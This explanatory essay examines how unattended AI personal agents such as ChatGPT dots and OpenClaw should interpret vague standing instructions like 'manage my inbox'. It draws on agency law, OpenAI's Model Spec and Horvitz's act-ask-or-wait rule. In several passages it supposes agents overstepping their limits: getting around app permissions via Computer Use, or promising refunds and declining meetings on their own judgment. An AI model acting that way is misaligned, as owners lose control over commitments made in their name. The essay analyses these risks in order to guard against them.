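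Software still needs a way to tell actions that only read data from actions that change it. OpenAI's documentation for Codex, its coding agent, describes one method. As of March 2026, Codex could ask for approval when the description of an app's tool included a label saying the tool had side effects. If a label marked the tool as destructive, Codex always required approval, even if another label called it read-only. Requiring approval when labels conflict is sensible, but the method relies on whoever built the tool to label it correctly, and an unlabelled tool that deletes things might get past this check. ChatGPT's scheduled tasks and dots may distinguish the two kinds of action differently.

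The line between reading and acting is also not always clear. Depending on how a mail tool works, opening a message can mark it as read, and an owner who looks only for unread messages would then miss it. In managed workspaces, ChatGPT can also work from synced copies of an organisation's data, so blocking an app's direct actions doesn't necessarily stop ChatGPT from retrieving information from those copies.

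ChatGPT may also be able to bypass app permissions through Computer Use, which lets it click, type and move files on the owner's own computer. The Next Web reports that it can do this as part of a scheduled task. The four settings in the table apply to connected apps, so limiting the Gmail connection to reading may not stop ChatGPT from pressing "Send" in a mail program that is open on the desktop. For ChatGPT Work as a whole, OpenAI stresses that users decide what the agent can access, when it checks in and when it needs approval.

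### Why OpenAI wants its agents to go first

Scheduled tasks mostly depend on the owner to think of them. In 2025, every task for OpenAI's agent still began with a user's request. Three members of the agent team told Sequoia Capital, an investment firm, that year that the agent should in future also do things for people before they ask.

The fullest argument for letting assistants act while the owner is away came with Pulse, an overnight research feature that OpenAI has since closed. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, OpenAI executive Simo argued that most people had used only a fraction of what the models could do, and that Pulse would help with things that matter to users "even when you don't think – or know how – to ask". Simo added that feedback would shape what Pulse did and that users would stay in control.

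This is a good argument for letting an assistant look around and make suggestions, because people can't request help they don't know is available. It's a weaker argument for letting the assistant act. Once the assistant has pointed out that the television is now $300 cheaper, the owner knows what to ask for and can answer yes or no.

When it comes to acting, OpenAI relies more on a comparison with human staff. At the launch of dots, chief executive Sam Altman said people could delegate ambitious work as they would to "a high agency engineer or a chief of staff", according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. OpenAI's Japanese launch page, *dots のご紹介* (2026), says owners will feel the value of a dot when, before they think to ask, it delivers work they might have finished themselves, and that projects they had no time for will start to look possible.

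The comparison with a chief of staff fits a dot that has had months of corrections better than one that its owner set up yesterday. A good chief of staff acts without asking, and an employer who had to approve every email would gain little from having one. But a chief of staff has usually spent months learning the employer's preferences, including which meetings they dislike, and can tell from a passing remark that plans have changed. A dot starts with whatever ChatGPT's memory contains and learns from there.

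Some users do get something valuable early on. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) describes how Ortiz, who had been one of the biggest sceptics of proactive agents and had seen few truly helpful uses for them, opened the Dots tab on a phone at random and set one up. Without any further input, Ortiz began to receive notifications about things the dot had noticed, and was "honestly amazed". This is one technology reporter's experience, and Ortiz gives no details of what the dot found. It supports Simo's argument, since Ortiz had not known what to ask for. It is weaker evidence about unrequested action, because a notification leaves the user to decide what to do.

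OpenAI also has commercial reasons. An assistant that finds its own work gives customers more reason to keep paying than one they forget to open. Altman told Ortiz that dots need a lot of computing power, and that starting with Pro subscribers would help OpenAI learn how people use them. OpenAI later offered companies a free period, and Ortiz thinks it hopes they will become "hooked".

### What a dot may do between conversations

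A dot has more resources than a scheduled task. It runs on its own computer in OpenAI's cloud, so it can work at any hour, even when the owner's laptop is off. OpenAI says it uses the GPT-6 Astra model and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Since 2 December 2026, a dot has also been able to sign in to websites through ChatGPT's password manager or 1Password, and OpenAI plans to give each dot its own email address.

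The dot does more in some of OpenAI's examples than in others. Watching several websites for apartments within the owner's budget only involves reading. A dot might also spot a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event the owner is organising and "help rearrange shifts". That could mean proposing a new rota to the owner or writing to the volunteers, which are very different kinds of help from the volunteers' point of view.

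The main limit on unrequested work is that it is read-only. *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) reports that dots can review connected apps between conversations but cannot change anything in them during this unrequested research. A dot that came across the Thursday invitation this way could read it, find the free hour in the calendar and tell the owner in the morning, but it could not accept the invitation.

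This is a much firmer limit than OpenClaw's written instructions about when to ask first. If a dot has only tools for reading, misjudging what the owner wants leads at worst to a useless notification during that run. But if the dot saves a wrong conclusion, it could rely on it in a later run that allows changes.

It is unclear whether the read-only limit also covers tasks that the owner has scheduled. Southern mentions scheduled checks alongside the review of connected apps, and nobody is present during either, so the limit may cover both. But a scheduled task carries an instruction from the owner, and scheduling "send the invoices on the first of the month" would be of little use if the dot could only read them. Ordinary ChatGPT scheduled tasks can take actions in connected apps if permissions allow. It is therefore safer for owners to assume that a task they schedule for a dot can also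 change things, and to word it accordingly.

Owners have some control over what an assistant does while they are away. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says that "you choose what it can do on its own", and that owners can review the work, redirect it, or pause the dot at any time. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) adds that owners can use Custom Rules to set preferences about what the dot does, and that a separate check takes place before the dot acts.

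A separate check is useful because it doesn't depend entirely on the judgment that produced the action. If a dot has concluded that "manage my inbox" includes cancelling a subscription, asking it again may well produce the same answer, but a second check could detect that the action ends a contract. A check can recognise a risky kind of action more easily than a wrong guess about the owner's wishes. It would have more trouble with the invitation, because accepting a meeting the owner secretly wants to avoid looks just like accepting one the owner is keen on.

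Custom Rules could help if the owner thinks of the right rule. It's easy to write "never accept meetings before ten" in advance, but few people would think to write "don't accept anything from the Thursday group, I'm considering leaving it". So the owner who most needs such a rule often realizes it only after the assistant's first mistake.

Ortiz reports that Plus subscribers in the United States can now complete purchases inside ChatGPT with Wallet, which requires the owner's approval. A new activity view in the ChatGPT app shows what a dot is doing in the background and lets the owner stop or redirect it. Both controls are useful when the owner has a phone at hand.

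At work, the employer may already have decided whether employees can use dots. OpenAI made dots available by default in eligible Enterprise, Edu and healthcare workspaces from 18 November 2026 unless an administrator opted out. Ortiz says OpenAI turns them on for enterprise teams on 13 January, after the free period. Each member still has to create a dot before it can do anything, so this default is milder than the weekly finances task, which starts running by itself.

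### When nobody answers

OpenAI's launch page for dots covers this question under the heading "You're always in control". While the owner is asleep, that control consists of rules they set earlier and points where the assistant must wait for approval.

A scheduled task in ChatGPT may need approval before it sends a message or changes data in another service. If it does, "the task pauses until you review it", according to OpenAI. An invitation to a meeting on Thursday, for example, would stay unanswered until the owner reviewed the task, which is harmless in that case.

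A drawback of requiring approval is that the whole task seems to pause along with the action. OpenAI advises owners whose event-triggered task has stopped responding to look for a pending approval. Suppose a task handles all mail from a client. At 11 p.m. the client sends an invitation, ChatGPT tries to accept it, and the task pauses for approval. At midnight the client writes again to say that the office has lost its internet connection and the morning's call will be by phone. If the pause works as OpenAI's advice suggests, the task won't read the second message until the owner has dealt with the invitation, even though reading it needs no permission.

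An approval can also come too late to be useful. A refund request for the television depends on the shop's price-match policy, and the lower price may be gone by the time the owner agrees. Since the agent found the price at night, it couldn't have asked earlier and can only mention the deadline, so that the owner knows which of several requests to open first.

OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT agent required the user's input for certain actions, such as checking out a shopping cart. But if it asked for feedback and the user gave none, it could "move forward automatically in some cases", according to *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT. People started this 2025 product with a live request, and OpenAI has since withdrawn it in favour of ChatGPT Work, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*.

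Going ahead without an answer is more defensible when the agent has asked a question than when it has asked for approval. If the owner doesn't say whether they prefer a chart in blue or green, the agent can pick one and mention it, but if it has asked whether to pay, it has to wait. Many questions fall in between. "Shall I suggest Thursday or Friday?" is about a preference, but acting on either choice means writing to somebody. OpenClaw discourages questions in isolated jobs, which leaves more of these choices to the agent.

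The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents* reports that OpenAI's agents for teams keep working while users are offline and ask for approvals along the way. A team may have an advantage over a single owner because a colleague might be awake, but this only helps if the colleague has the authority to approve the action and knows enough to judge it.

When scheduled tasks arrived in February 2026, Anthropic's Cowork, a general-purpose agent related to its coding tool Claude Code, could not always run them while the owner was away. Willison (2026), a software developer, quoted Anthropic's warning that tasks ran only while the owner's computer was awake and the Claude desktop app was open. If a task came due at any other time, Cowork ran it once the computer woke up or the owner reopened the app. Willison hoped Anthropic was working on a cloud version.

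This limit is annoying for anyone who wants a briefing ready at breakfast, but it makes accidental supervision more likely. A job set for 3 a.m. on a closed laptop runs when the owner opens it at half past eight, so someone is likely to be at the keyboard if the agent does something odd. The job also runs five and a half hours late, however, and if the instruction was "accept if the slot is still free", the slot may have been taken by then. A dot on its own cloud computer runs the job on time, but without the owner being there by accident to supervise it.

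Frequent approval requests cause a different problem, because owners may start approving them without much thought. An owner who wakes up to twelve approval cards, most for tasks like filing a receipt or confirming a dentist's appointment, will probably read the first few carefully. By the ninth, they may be pressing "Allow" by habit, and the gate could record their consent to forwarding a contract to the wrong person.

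The approval cards make it easy to stop the interruptions. Alongside "Deny" and "Allow once", OpenAI may offer a button that approves the current action and also permits future low-risk actions from the same connected account. Some personal accounts also have an "Always allow" button. An owner who presses either button to avoid more prompts also changes what ChatGPT may do later, while they are away. OpenAI withholds "Always allow" from members of managed workspaces and from actions that need additional safety review, so the riskiest actions should still produce a prompt or a refusal. But owners could permit more than they intended in ordinary cases, such as meetings and polite replies.

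Owners can avoid some of this by how they word a task. A scheduled task that has to send replies may stop at the first one. If it only has to read the mail and list proposed replies in the ChatGPT conversation, it needs only "Allow read actions" and can get through the whole inbox overnight. The owner can then review all the proposals together and notice, for example, that two of them would accept meetings at the same hour.

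## How should "manage my inbox" be read when nobody is asking?

Giving an assistant full access to a mail account is not the same as telling it what to do there. "Manage my inbox" could mean anything from "tell me what has arrived" to "run my correspondence for me". If the assistant runs while the owner is unavailable, it has to choose an interpretation by itself.

Suppose three emails are waiting that night. One is a trade newsletter that the owner hasn't opened since early September. Another is the invitation to Thursday's 10 o'clock meeting. The third is from a client who is furious that a report is three days late and wants part of the fee back.

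### Four readings of one instruction

On the narrowest reading of "manage my inbox", the assistant only reads the mail and tells the owner what is there. A slightly wider reading also allows reversible steps, such as sorting, labelling and drafting. On a precedent reading, the assistant does what the owner has done before in similar cases. On a goals reading, it does whatever seems to serve the owner's aims, even if the owner has never done anything like it.

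| Reading | Newsletter | Meeting invitation | Angry client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report only | Lists it in the morning summary | Reports the invitation and the free hour | Puts the complaint at the top of the summary |
| Reversible steps | Moves it to a newsletter folder | Drafts an acceptance | Labels the email urgent and drafts a reply |
| Precedent | Archives it, if the owner usually does | Accepts, if the owner has accepted this sender's invitations before | Finds no similar case, so leaves a draft or stretches an old case to fit |
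| Goals | Unsubscribes | Accepts, or declines to keep the morning free for the late report | Apologises, promises a date and perhaps offers a discount |

The choice of reading barely matters for the newsletter. Even if the assistant unsubscribes wrongly, the owner can sign up again.

How the assistant interprets the instruction determines what reply the organiser gets to the invitation. An assistant that only reports or drafts sends no answer before morning, while one that follows precedent accepts, and one that pursues the owner's goals may decline because the owner needs Thursday morning to finish the client's report. The goals reading can therefore produce the opposite reply to the precedent reading, rather than simply adding to the actions that precedent allows.

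The client's email is the hardest to handle. The owner may lose the client if nobody replies before morning, so an assistant pursuing the owner's goals would apologise and promise the report by Friday. The owner might have written the same reply, but only the owner knows whether Friday is possible, and an apology concedes that the delay was the owner's fault, which the owner may dispute.

Reversible steps are also harder to identify than they seem. The assistant can move the client's email into a "Complaints" folder and move it back with one command, but if the owner looks only at the main inbox, the client may have left before anyone sees the message. AI Engineer's *Personal Agents*, a guide for software developers, distinguishes text an assistant composes privately from a draft it saves in Gmail, because the saved draft already changes the account. An owner clearing drafts in a hurry could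 send it.

To follow precedent, the assistant has to decide which past cases are similar, but past behaviour rarely shows the reason behind it. AI Engineer describes Calendar Apprentice, a scheduling program from 1994 that learned from its users' corrections. When a user cut a proposed meeting from 60 minutes to 30, the change alone didn't show whether the user wanted all such meetings shorter or just that one. An email assistant's acceptances also end up in the same sent folder as the owner's, so after a few months, what looks like the owner's habit may mostly reflect the assistant's own decisions.

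### How much should the assistant assume?

The word "manage" favours a broad reading. Someone hired to manage an inbox would be expected to do more than summarise it. The owner presumably gave a standing mandate to avoid making these decisions one at a time, and under a narrow reading they would still have to make them all. Doing nothing also affects other people, since a client who gets no reply may take the silence as an answer.

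OpenAI accepts part of this argument. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, concedes that asking for confirmation at every step would often be impractical. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in the details of vague instructions themselves, while carefully controlling their effects on the outside world.

On the other hand, three words are weak evidence that the owner has thought about refunds. Someone who types "manage my inbox" is probably picturing newsletters and dentist's appointments. A narrow reading is also easier to correct. An owner who finds a good draft in the morning can tell the assistant to send the next one, but if the assistant has already promised a refund, the owner must either pay it or break the promise. The assistant can also learn what owners want from their edits to drafts, before anyone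 else is affected.

A single model may interpret the same phrase for a great many owners, so it could repeat one misreading in all their accounts on the same night, whereas a human assistant who misreads an instruction harms one employer.

A broad reading of "manage my inbox" is easiest to justify for newsletters, where mistakes do little harm, and hardest to justify for emails involving the client. This suggests that the same instruction should give the assistant more freedom with some emails than with others.

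### What the law of agency would make of it

People have long given one another vague standing instructions, and the law of agency has rules for interpreting them. Lawyers call the person who gives the instruction the principal and the person who acts on it the agent. In the United States, the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises the rules in its Restatement (Third) of Agency. Courts often cite the Restatement, although it is not a statute.

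Under section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority if, when acting, it reasonably believes that the principal wants the action, based on what the principal has communicated. The belief must therefore be reasonable when the agent acts at 3 a.m. on Wednesday, even though the owner gave the instruction weeks earlier.

Section 2.02 extends this authority to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a teaching text, gives the example of an agent whose principal tells them to drive a package across the country. The agent may buy petrol on the principal's behalf without being told to.

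Under the same section, if the agent knows what the principal means by certain words, that meaning applies. If not, the agent must read them as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the context, the circumstances the agent has notice of, and the agent's duty of loyalty. So if an owner once explained "by manage I mean sort", "manage" means sort, even if other people use the word more broadly.

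Incidental authority has limits. In an Open Casebook example, Paul hires Adam to buy first-edition gaming books, and Adam may sign a purchase contract. But if the seller is Paul's enemy from school and adds a clause sending Paul's old bullying claims to arbitration, Adam has no authority to agree to it. The example adapts *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina*, a 2018 case in which a tax and estate planning lawyer signed an arbitration agreement included in a client's hospital admission form. The court held that the lawyer had no authority to sign it.

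An email assistant could easily make a similar mistake by ticking a box on a registration page. Such terms can also appear on physical goods. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a dispute over whether terms on packages of roof shingles bound homeowners whose roofers had ordered and opened the packages.

The legal test gives the assistant different amounts of freedom with the three emails. Archiving a newsletter is incidental to managing an inbox, much as buying petrol is incidental to a delivery. Accepting the invitation may also be incidental, if the assistant has seen the owner accept similar ones and knows of no reason to refuse. The assistant could arguably also tell the client that the owner will reply in the morning. Returning part of the fee goes well beyond that, because it spends the owner's money to settle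 a dispute that the instruction didn't cover.

The comparison with a human assistant is harder to apply when it depends on what the agent knows. A human assistant who heard the owner grumble on Monday about the Thursday group would still remember it on Wednesday, but an OpenClaw job in a fresh session may not receive the remark. If "the agent" means this one run, accepting the invitation was reasonable. If it means the whole system, including its stored conversations, the agent had been told of the owner's doubts and should have waited. Most owners would surely expect one assistant that remembers what they told it.

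Software also falls outside the Restatement's definition of agency, which requires two persons and the agent's consent to act. A human agent who exceeds their authority breaches a duty to the principal, who can hold them responsible. A language model can't pay for a refund it shouldn't have promised, so the owner or perhaps the developer bears the loss.

Private limits on the assistant may not protect the owner from outsiders either. Under section 2.03, an agent can bind a principal without actual authority if an outsider reasonably believes the authority exists and that belief is traceable to the principal. An email from the owner's account gives a client good reason to believe the authority exists. So an owner who told the assistant never to discuss fees could still be held to a refund it promised a client in writing, although courts might treat a message written by software differently.

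### Is the assistant more like a trustee?

Winston Ma, who teaches at New York University's law school, argues in Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* (2026) that a trustee is now a closer comparison than an ordinary agent. Ma finds in OpenClaw something like each of the features that distinguish a trustee: authority that runs continuously, discretion, loyalty to a beneficiary, and accountability to people who may never have authorised the relationship.

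Continuous authority and discretion both apply to an agent told to "manage my inbox for the week", one of Ma's examples, because it can act at any hour and choose its own methods. Loyalty and accountability apply less well, as Ma concedes. The software has no legal personality, nobody can sue it, and its loyalty is "ultimately a system prompt" that courts can't enforce.

The analogy also has a problem that Ma doesn't discuss. Trustees generally have to use their own judgment about what is good for the beneficiary, while agents stay under the principal's control and must interpret instructions as the principal meant them. The owner of an inbox usually wants the assistant to act as an agent, and will be awake in a few hours to give new instructions. If the owner wants to attend Thursday's meeting, an assistant that declines it for the owner's good has overstepped, even if the morning would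 be better spent on the report.

The trustee analogy supports the goals reading, the riskiest of the four, if it is used to decide what an assistant may do. It is more useful for deciding what duties the assistant has. People expect trustees to keep proper records and not to profit from their position, and they could reasonably expect the same of software with continuous access to their mail. Ma asks which steps, such as signing a contract, will still need a human, and for which steps a certified, auditable log of the agent's actions could be enough.

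### What OpenAI tells its models and its users

OpenAI added rules for agents to the Model Spec in September 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* compare the model to a consultant working under a Scope of Work for a client. The model may act only with the user's "explicit or implicit agreement" on the permitted actions, subgoals and costs. Past behavior may sometimes count as implicit agreement, since a user who has accepted every invitation from one sender has arguably agreed to accept the next.

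The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec says the user and the model should share a clear understanding of which subgoals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when the model must pause for clarification or approval. OpenAI tells the model to keep to this scope even if an action outside it seems to be in the user's best interest. If the model can't finish the task within the scope, it should tell the user and ask for approval. This rules out the goals reading unless the owner has agreed to it.

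Another passage describes a case similar to that of the angry client. If a user is in a difficult situation with a peer, the model may suggest how to approach that person, but "in no circumstances" should it message them on its own to resolve the issue. An owner could object that "manage my inbox" covers replying to people. The rule allows goals that the instructions state directly or logically dictate, so a short acknowledgement might qualify, but negotiating a refund is much harder to fit under the rule.

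In another OpenAI example, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from newsletters they don't read and delete old promotional emails. In the approved response, the assistant offers to show the user a list before unsubscribing and to archive the promotions so the user can recover them. OpenAI treats starting the deletions immediately as a violation, even though the user has just asked for them.

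That response only works if somebody is there to answer. For an unattended run, OpenAI's general advice is more useful: when the user's goals are unclear, an agent should be cautious and minimise the irreversible harm a misunderstanding could cause. The assistant could therefore archive the newsletter at night and ask about unsubscribing in the morning. In practice this is close to the reversible-steps reading, but it gives the assistant more freedom where the owner has clearly agreed to it.

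OpenAI's Model Spec requires every scope to include a "shutdown timer", after which the assistant stops acting until the user confirms a new scope. This requirement fits standing mandates badly. OpenAI suggests recording the scope in a structured form, with fields for the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost, but "manage my inbox" specifies none of these. OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, so owners can't assume that a model will supply the missing limits. The company revised the document in August 2026, but its summary of the changes doesn't mention autonomy.

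In a list of tips on data safety and privacy, OpenAI advised users of its former ChatGPT agent to avoid open-ended prompts such as "Check my email and handle everything". This applies equally well to interpretation, and "manage my inbox" is hardly more precise. The advice is harder to follow with Dots, which OpenAI promotes partly for finding work before the owner asks. An owner who wants that kind of help has to leave the task somewhat open and rely more on permissions and Custom Rules to limit what the Dot does.

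### Writing the mandate out

OpenClaw's *Standing orders* gives owners a format for writing a mandate out in full. A standing order grants an agent "permanent operating authority" for one defined programme of work. The owner specifies the scope (what the agent may do), triggers (when to do it), approval gates (what needs the owner's consent first) and escalation rules (when to stop and ask for help). *Standing orders* recommends putting the order in AGENTS.md, the workspace instructions file. It warns that standing orders "become suggestions" without a scheduled job, which starts the work and refers to the order instead of repeating it.

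OpenClaw's own inbox example is modest. At eight each weekday, the agent checks the mail for new alerts, categorises and stores each item, sends the owner a summary and escalates anything it doesn't recognise. It has five minutes for this, and the instructions don't tell it to reply to anyone.

A more ambitious order for the owner with the three emails might look like this:

| Part | Instruction |
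|---|---|
| Scope | Archive newsletters I haven't opened for three months. Accept meetings with colleagues in free weekday slots between ten and four. Draft replies to clients. |
| Triggers | Weekdays at 8 a.m., and whenever a client writes. |
| Approval gates | Ask before sending anything to a client, declining a meeting, unsubscribing or deleting. |
| Escalation rules | Message me at any hour if a client threatens to leave. If you can't tell what an email is about, leave it alone and list it in the morning. |

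OpenClaw also recommends adding a list of things not to do, which could include discussing fees.

Under the order, the agent archives the newsletter and can't send the client anything without permission. But how it handles the invitation now depends on whether the sender counts as a colleague, and someone at a partner firm who has worked with the owner for years might or might not. The proposed hour may look free only because the owner never puts the school run in the calendar. The client has demanded a refund without quite threatening to leave, so the agent still has to judge whether to wake the owner.

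An assistant that applies the order to one email at a time could also accept ten meetings that each satisfy it but together leave no time to write the report. AI Engineer recommends limiting totals as well as individual actions, so the owner could add "no more than two meetings a day".

OpenClaw tells owners to have the agent carry out each task, verify the result and report it. The agent checks only that the work happened, for example that a file exists or a message arrived, so it could correctly confirm that it had accepted a meeting the owner never wanted.

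OpenClaw advises owners to give an agent narrow authority at first and expand it as trust grows, and to avoid instructions like "do whatever you think is best". In its social media example, the owner reviews every post for the first 30 days, after which the agent has standing approval. A fixed period is easy to write down, but if no difficult post comes up in those 30 days, the owner learns little about how the agent would handle one. For an inbox, widening authority by type of email would be safer. After a month of drafts that needed no editing, the owner could let the agent confirm appointments by itself but continue to review replies to complaints.

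### Goals that have lapsed

OpenClaw encourages owners to update their orders as their needs change, but its format has no field for an end date. Suppose an owner was looking for a new job in October and told the assistant to accept calls with recruiters. In November the owner signed a contract with a new employer, and a copy is in the inbox, but nobody cancelled the instruction. In December a recruiter proposes a call for Monday.

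Under section 3.09 of the Restatement, an agent's authority ends when the agent "should reasonably conclude" from new circumstances that the principal would no longer agree to the action. A human assistant who had seen the contract would stop accepting these calls, or at least ask, without waiting for the owner to revoke permission. But a scheduled job that looks only for emails from recruiters may never show the model the contract.

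OpenClaw's developers became more cautious about old tasks. When the project was called Clawdbot, the default heartbeat prompt told the agent to "Consider outstanding tasks". By mid-2026, they had replaced this with an instruction not to infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats. The documentation doesn't explain the change, but the old wording was risky because chat histories record what owners ask for much more reliably than what they finish or abandon. If an owner asks the agent to book a plumber but then books one by phone, the agent could easily book a second one when it reviews outstanding tasks.

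The newer instruction makes the agent more likely to make the opposite mistake and drop a request the owner still cares about. The owner can save an instruction in a file to prevent this, but that instruction can also go stale, because nothing in the file shows that the job search is over. OpenClaw again took a cautious approach when it converted heartbeats into ordinary jobs, keeping the current session's pending results but not carrying facts from expired sessions into new conversations.

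AI Engineer suggests that each time an agent resumes a task, it should check whether the person still wants the goal, whether they have already achieved it some other way, whether the underlying information has changed, and whether the agent still has authority. Software can do some of this automatically. For example, Google Calendar gives each version of an event a tag, and an agent can make its change conditional on the tag being unchanged. If the owner has edited the event in the meantime, the calendar rejects the agent's change. A rejection shows that the event is different, but the agent still has to work out what the owner now wants.

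Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Task-oriented Agent*, tested how well models handle goals that change. They simulated users who were buying a car, looking for a home or booking tickets. The agent had to watch for suitable offers, tell the user when one appeared and otherwise stay silent. In the harder cases, the user asked for something different after the first offer. Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, completed 98% of the simple cases but only 72% of the 54 harder ones. An open model that the researchers had trained for the task completed 85% of the harder cases, seven more than Claude Sonnet 4.

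These simulated users were unusually helpful, because they replied at once and stated their new wishes. The agent marked a task as completed only when the user said it had met their needs, and as failed only when the user refused, showed disappointment or cancelled. Under those rules, the owner who found a job and stopped thinking about recruiters would leave the task open indefinitely.

### When the owner says nothing

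An owner's silence can mean that they agree, haven't read the assistant's report, or have forgotten the mandate exists. AI Engineer cites a 2022 study by Malkin, Wagner and Egelman in which 23 pairs of people used a simulated voice assistant that could act proactively. Some participants assumed that continuing permissions would expire, and only a minority used the feature for reviewing them. The study was small and relied on a simulation, but it gives reason to doubt that owners still want every mandate they haven't cancelled.

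The assistant gains no new authority when its question goes unanswered. If it asks at midnight whether to offer the client a discount and hears nothing, it should not offer one. AI Engineer treats silence, a refusal and an expired request all as a lack of approval.

Silence after a report is better evidence, provided the owner has read it. If the owner opens the summary every morning for a month and never objects to the archived newsletters, the assistant can reasonably keep archiving them, but it can't infer permission to start unsubscribing, because, as AI Engineer puts it, past approvals never "silently enlarge the grant".

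The Restatement sets a higher standard for consent to conduct that would otherwise breach an agent's duty of loyalty, such as using the principal's confidential information for someone else's purposes. Under section 8.06, the agent must generally disclose all the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. The consent must also cover a specific act, or a type of act that the principal could expect in the ordinary course of the work. By that standard, a user who approved a summary that read "handled 14 emails" would not have consented to anything unusual the assistant did with them.

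Sections 2.05 and 2.06 cover cases where someone relies, to their detriment, on a deal that an agent had no authority to make. A principal who knew that this might happen and took no reasonable steps to correct the mistake may be liable. If courts applied the same principle to software, an owner who learned on Wednesday morning that the assistant had promised a refund would need to write to the client promptly, even if the assistant had no authority to promise it.

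A standing mandate with an expiry date ends if the owner says nothing. Without an expiry date, the assistant goes on accepting calls from recruiters until the owner remembers to stop it. With a one-month limit, the assistant has to ask after a month whether the owner is still looking for a job, and it stops if it gets no answer. But a mandate the owner still wants may run out while they are on holiday, when they most need somebody to manage the inbox.

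## When should the agent act, ask or stay silent?

Even if a mandate clearly covers an action, the owner may not want it on a particular occasion. An agent with permission to accept meetings still has to decide whether to accept an invitation for Thursday. At 3 a.m. it has only indirect evidence of what the owner wants, such as the free hour in the calendar and the owner's earlier emails to the sender. It can accept, ask the owner or do nothing, and any of these could be a mistake.

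### Horvitz's rule

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives a rule for this choice that researchers still build on. There are four possible outcomes, because the user may or may not want an action and the program may or may not take it. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. The program should choose the option with the highest average utility.

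The rule is easiest to apply with two quantities. Let C be the loss from an unwanted action, compared with leaving things alone, and let B be the gain from a wanted action, compared with not getting it. If the owner wants the action with probability p, acting beats doing nothing by pB − (1 − p)C on average. This is positive only when p is greater than

p* = C / (C + B)

Suppose a reply that the owner wanted has a benefit of 0.4, because it saves a few minutes, and an unwanted reply has a harm of 5, because the owner has to apologise for it. These numbers are invented, and only their ratio matters. Then p* is 5/5.4, or about 0.93, so an agent that is 90% sure the owner wants the reply should not send it. Wrongly archiving a message has a harm of perhaps 0.2, because the owner can still find it. With the same benefit of 0.4, p* falls to about 0.33, so the agent should archive a message even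 if the owner is somewhat more likely than not to want it kept in the inbox.

Horvitz built the rule into LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's Outlook. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar with an appointment filled in. The user still had to save the appointment, so after a wrong guess they had to do little more than close a window. If an unattended agent wrongly accepts a meeting, it has already written to somebody else, so its C is much larger.

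The harm from a wrong choice also depends on the user's situation. Horvitz pointed out that unwanted help does more harm when someone is concentrating, and that failing to help does more harm when they are in a hurry. Silent work doesn't distract a sleeping user, but they can't catch a mistake before it affects other people.

An agent can sometimes lower C by doing less. When LookOut couldn't work out the exact time of a meeting, it showed the user the whole week instead of guessing. Suppose that, for the angry client's email, an apology with a promised delivery date would gain 2 if the owner wanted it and lose 5 if not, while a short note saying the owner will reply in the morning would gain 1.5 or lose 0.5. The thresholds are about 0.71 for the apology and 0.25 for the note. A probability of 80% is above both, but the apology is worth 0.6 on average and the note 1.1. The agent therefore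 has to compare the possible actions with each other as well as with silence.

### What a question costs

Horvitz treated asking as a third option with its own utilities. In the simplest case, a question costs the owner an amount q whatever the answer, and the owner answers immediately. Asking is then better than silence if p is above q/B, and acting is better than asking if p is above 1 − q/C. With q = 0.1, the earlier examples become:

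| Action | C | B | Threshold without asking | Stay silent | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a reply | 5 | 0.4 | 0.93 | Below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.98 | Above 0.98 |
| Archive a message | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.33 | Below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.50 | Above 0.50 |

The agent should ask before most replies but rarely before archiving a message. If the penalty for asking rises to 0.15, asking before archiving is never the best option, but asking before replying often still is.

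Asking at night disturbs the owner more, which raises q. If waking them does 1 unit of harm, the agent should never do it for a reply worth 0.4. But if an airline has cancelled the owner's morning flight, and hearing about it too late would do 20 units of harm, waking them is better than silence when there is more than a 5% chance that they want to know. Saving the question for the morning keeps q low but may reduce the benefit. If the reply would be worth half as much by then, the agent should ask when p is between 0.50 and about 0.94, stay silent when p is lower, and act at once when it is higher.

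The wording of a question also affects how disruptive it is. In a study of 20 people for *ProAgent* (2025), participants often saw generic questions about whether they needed help as unnecessary interruptions. They preferred concrete information, such as arrival times and price comparisons. "You're free on Thursday at ten. Accept Anna's meeting?" is therefore probably less disruptive than "Would you like help with your inbox?", because the owner can answer it without looking anything up.

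Agents can also ask too few questions. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) reports a study in which 33 people with programming experience each worked on a software problem with one of three agents. Participants often complained that GPT-5 asked too little. An agent trained to ask more got the number of questions about right in 79% of cases, although some people still found its questions excessive or too generic. But these participants were already working on the task, so a question disturbed them much less than it would disturb someone in bed.

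### Waiting until morning, and what no benefit can justify

An agent overstates the benefit of accepting the invitation at 3 a.m. if it compares that with never accepting, because it could also accept at eight. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) includes this option in the value of silence, since a silent agent can keep observing and act later. B should therefore measure only what the owner loses through the delay. If accepting at eight is almost as good as accepting at three, B might be 0.01. With C at 1, p* is then about 0.99, so the agent should wait unless it is nearly certain. The same reasoning applies to most mail that arrives overnight.

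Tang and colleagues also explain that a question provides no useful information if no answer would change the agent's beliefs, permissions or next action, though asking might still be polite.

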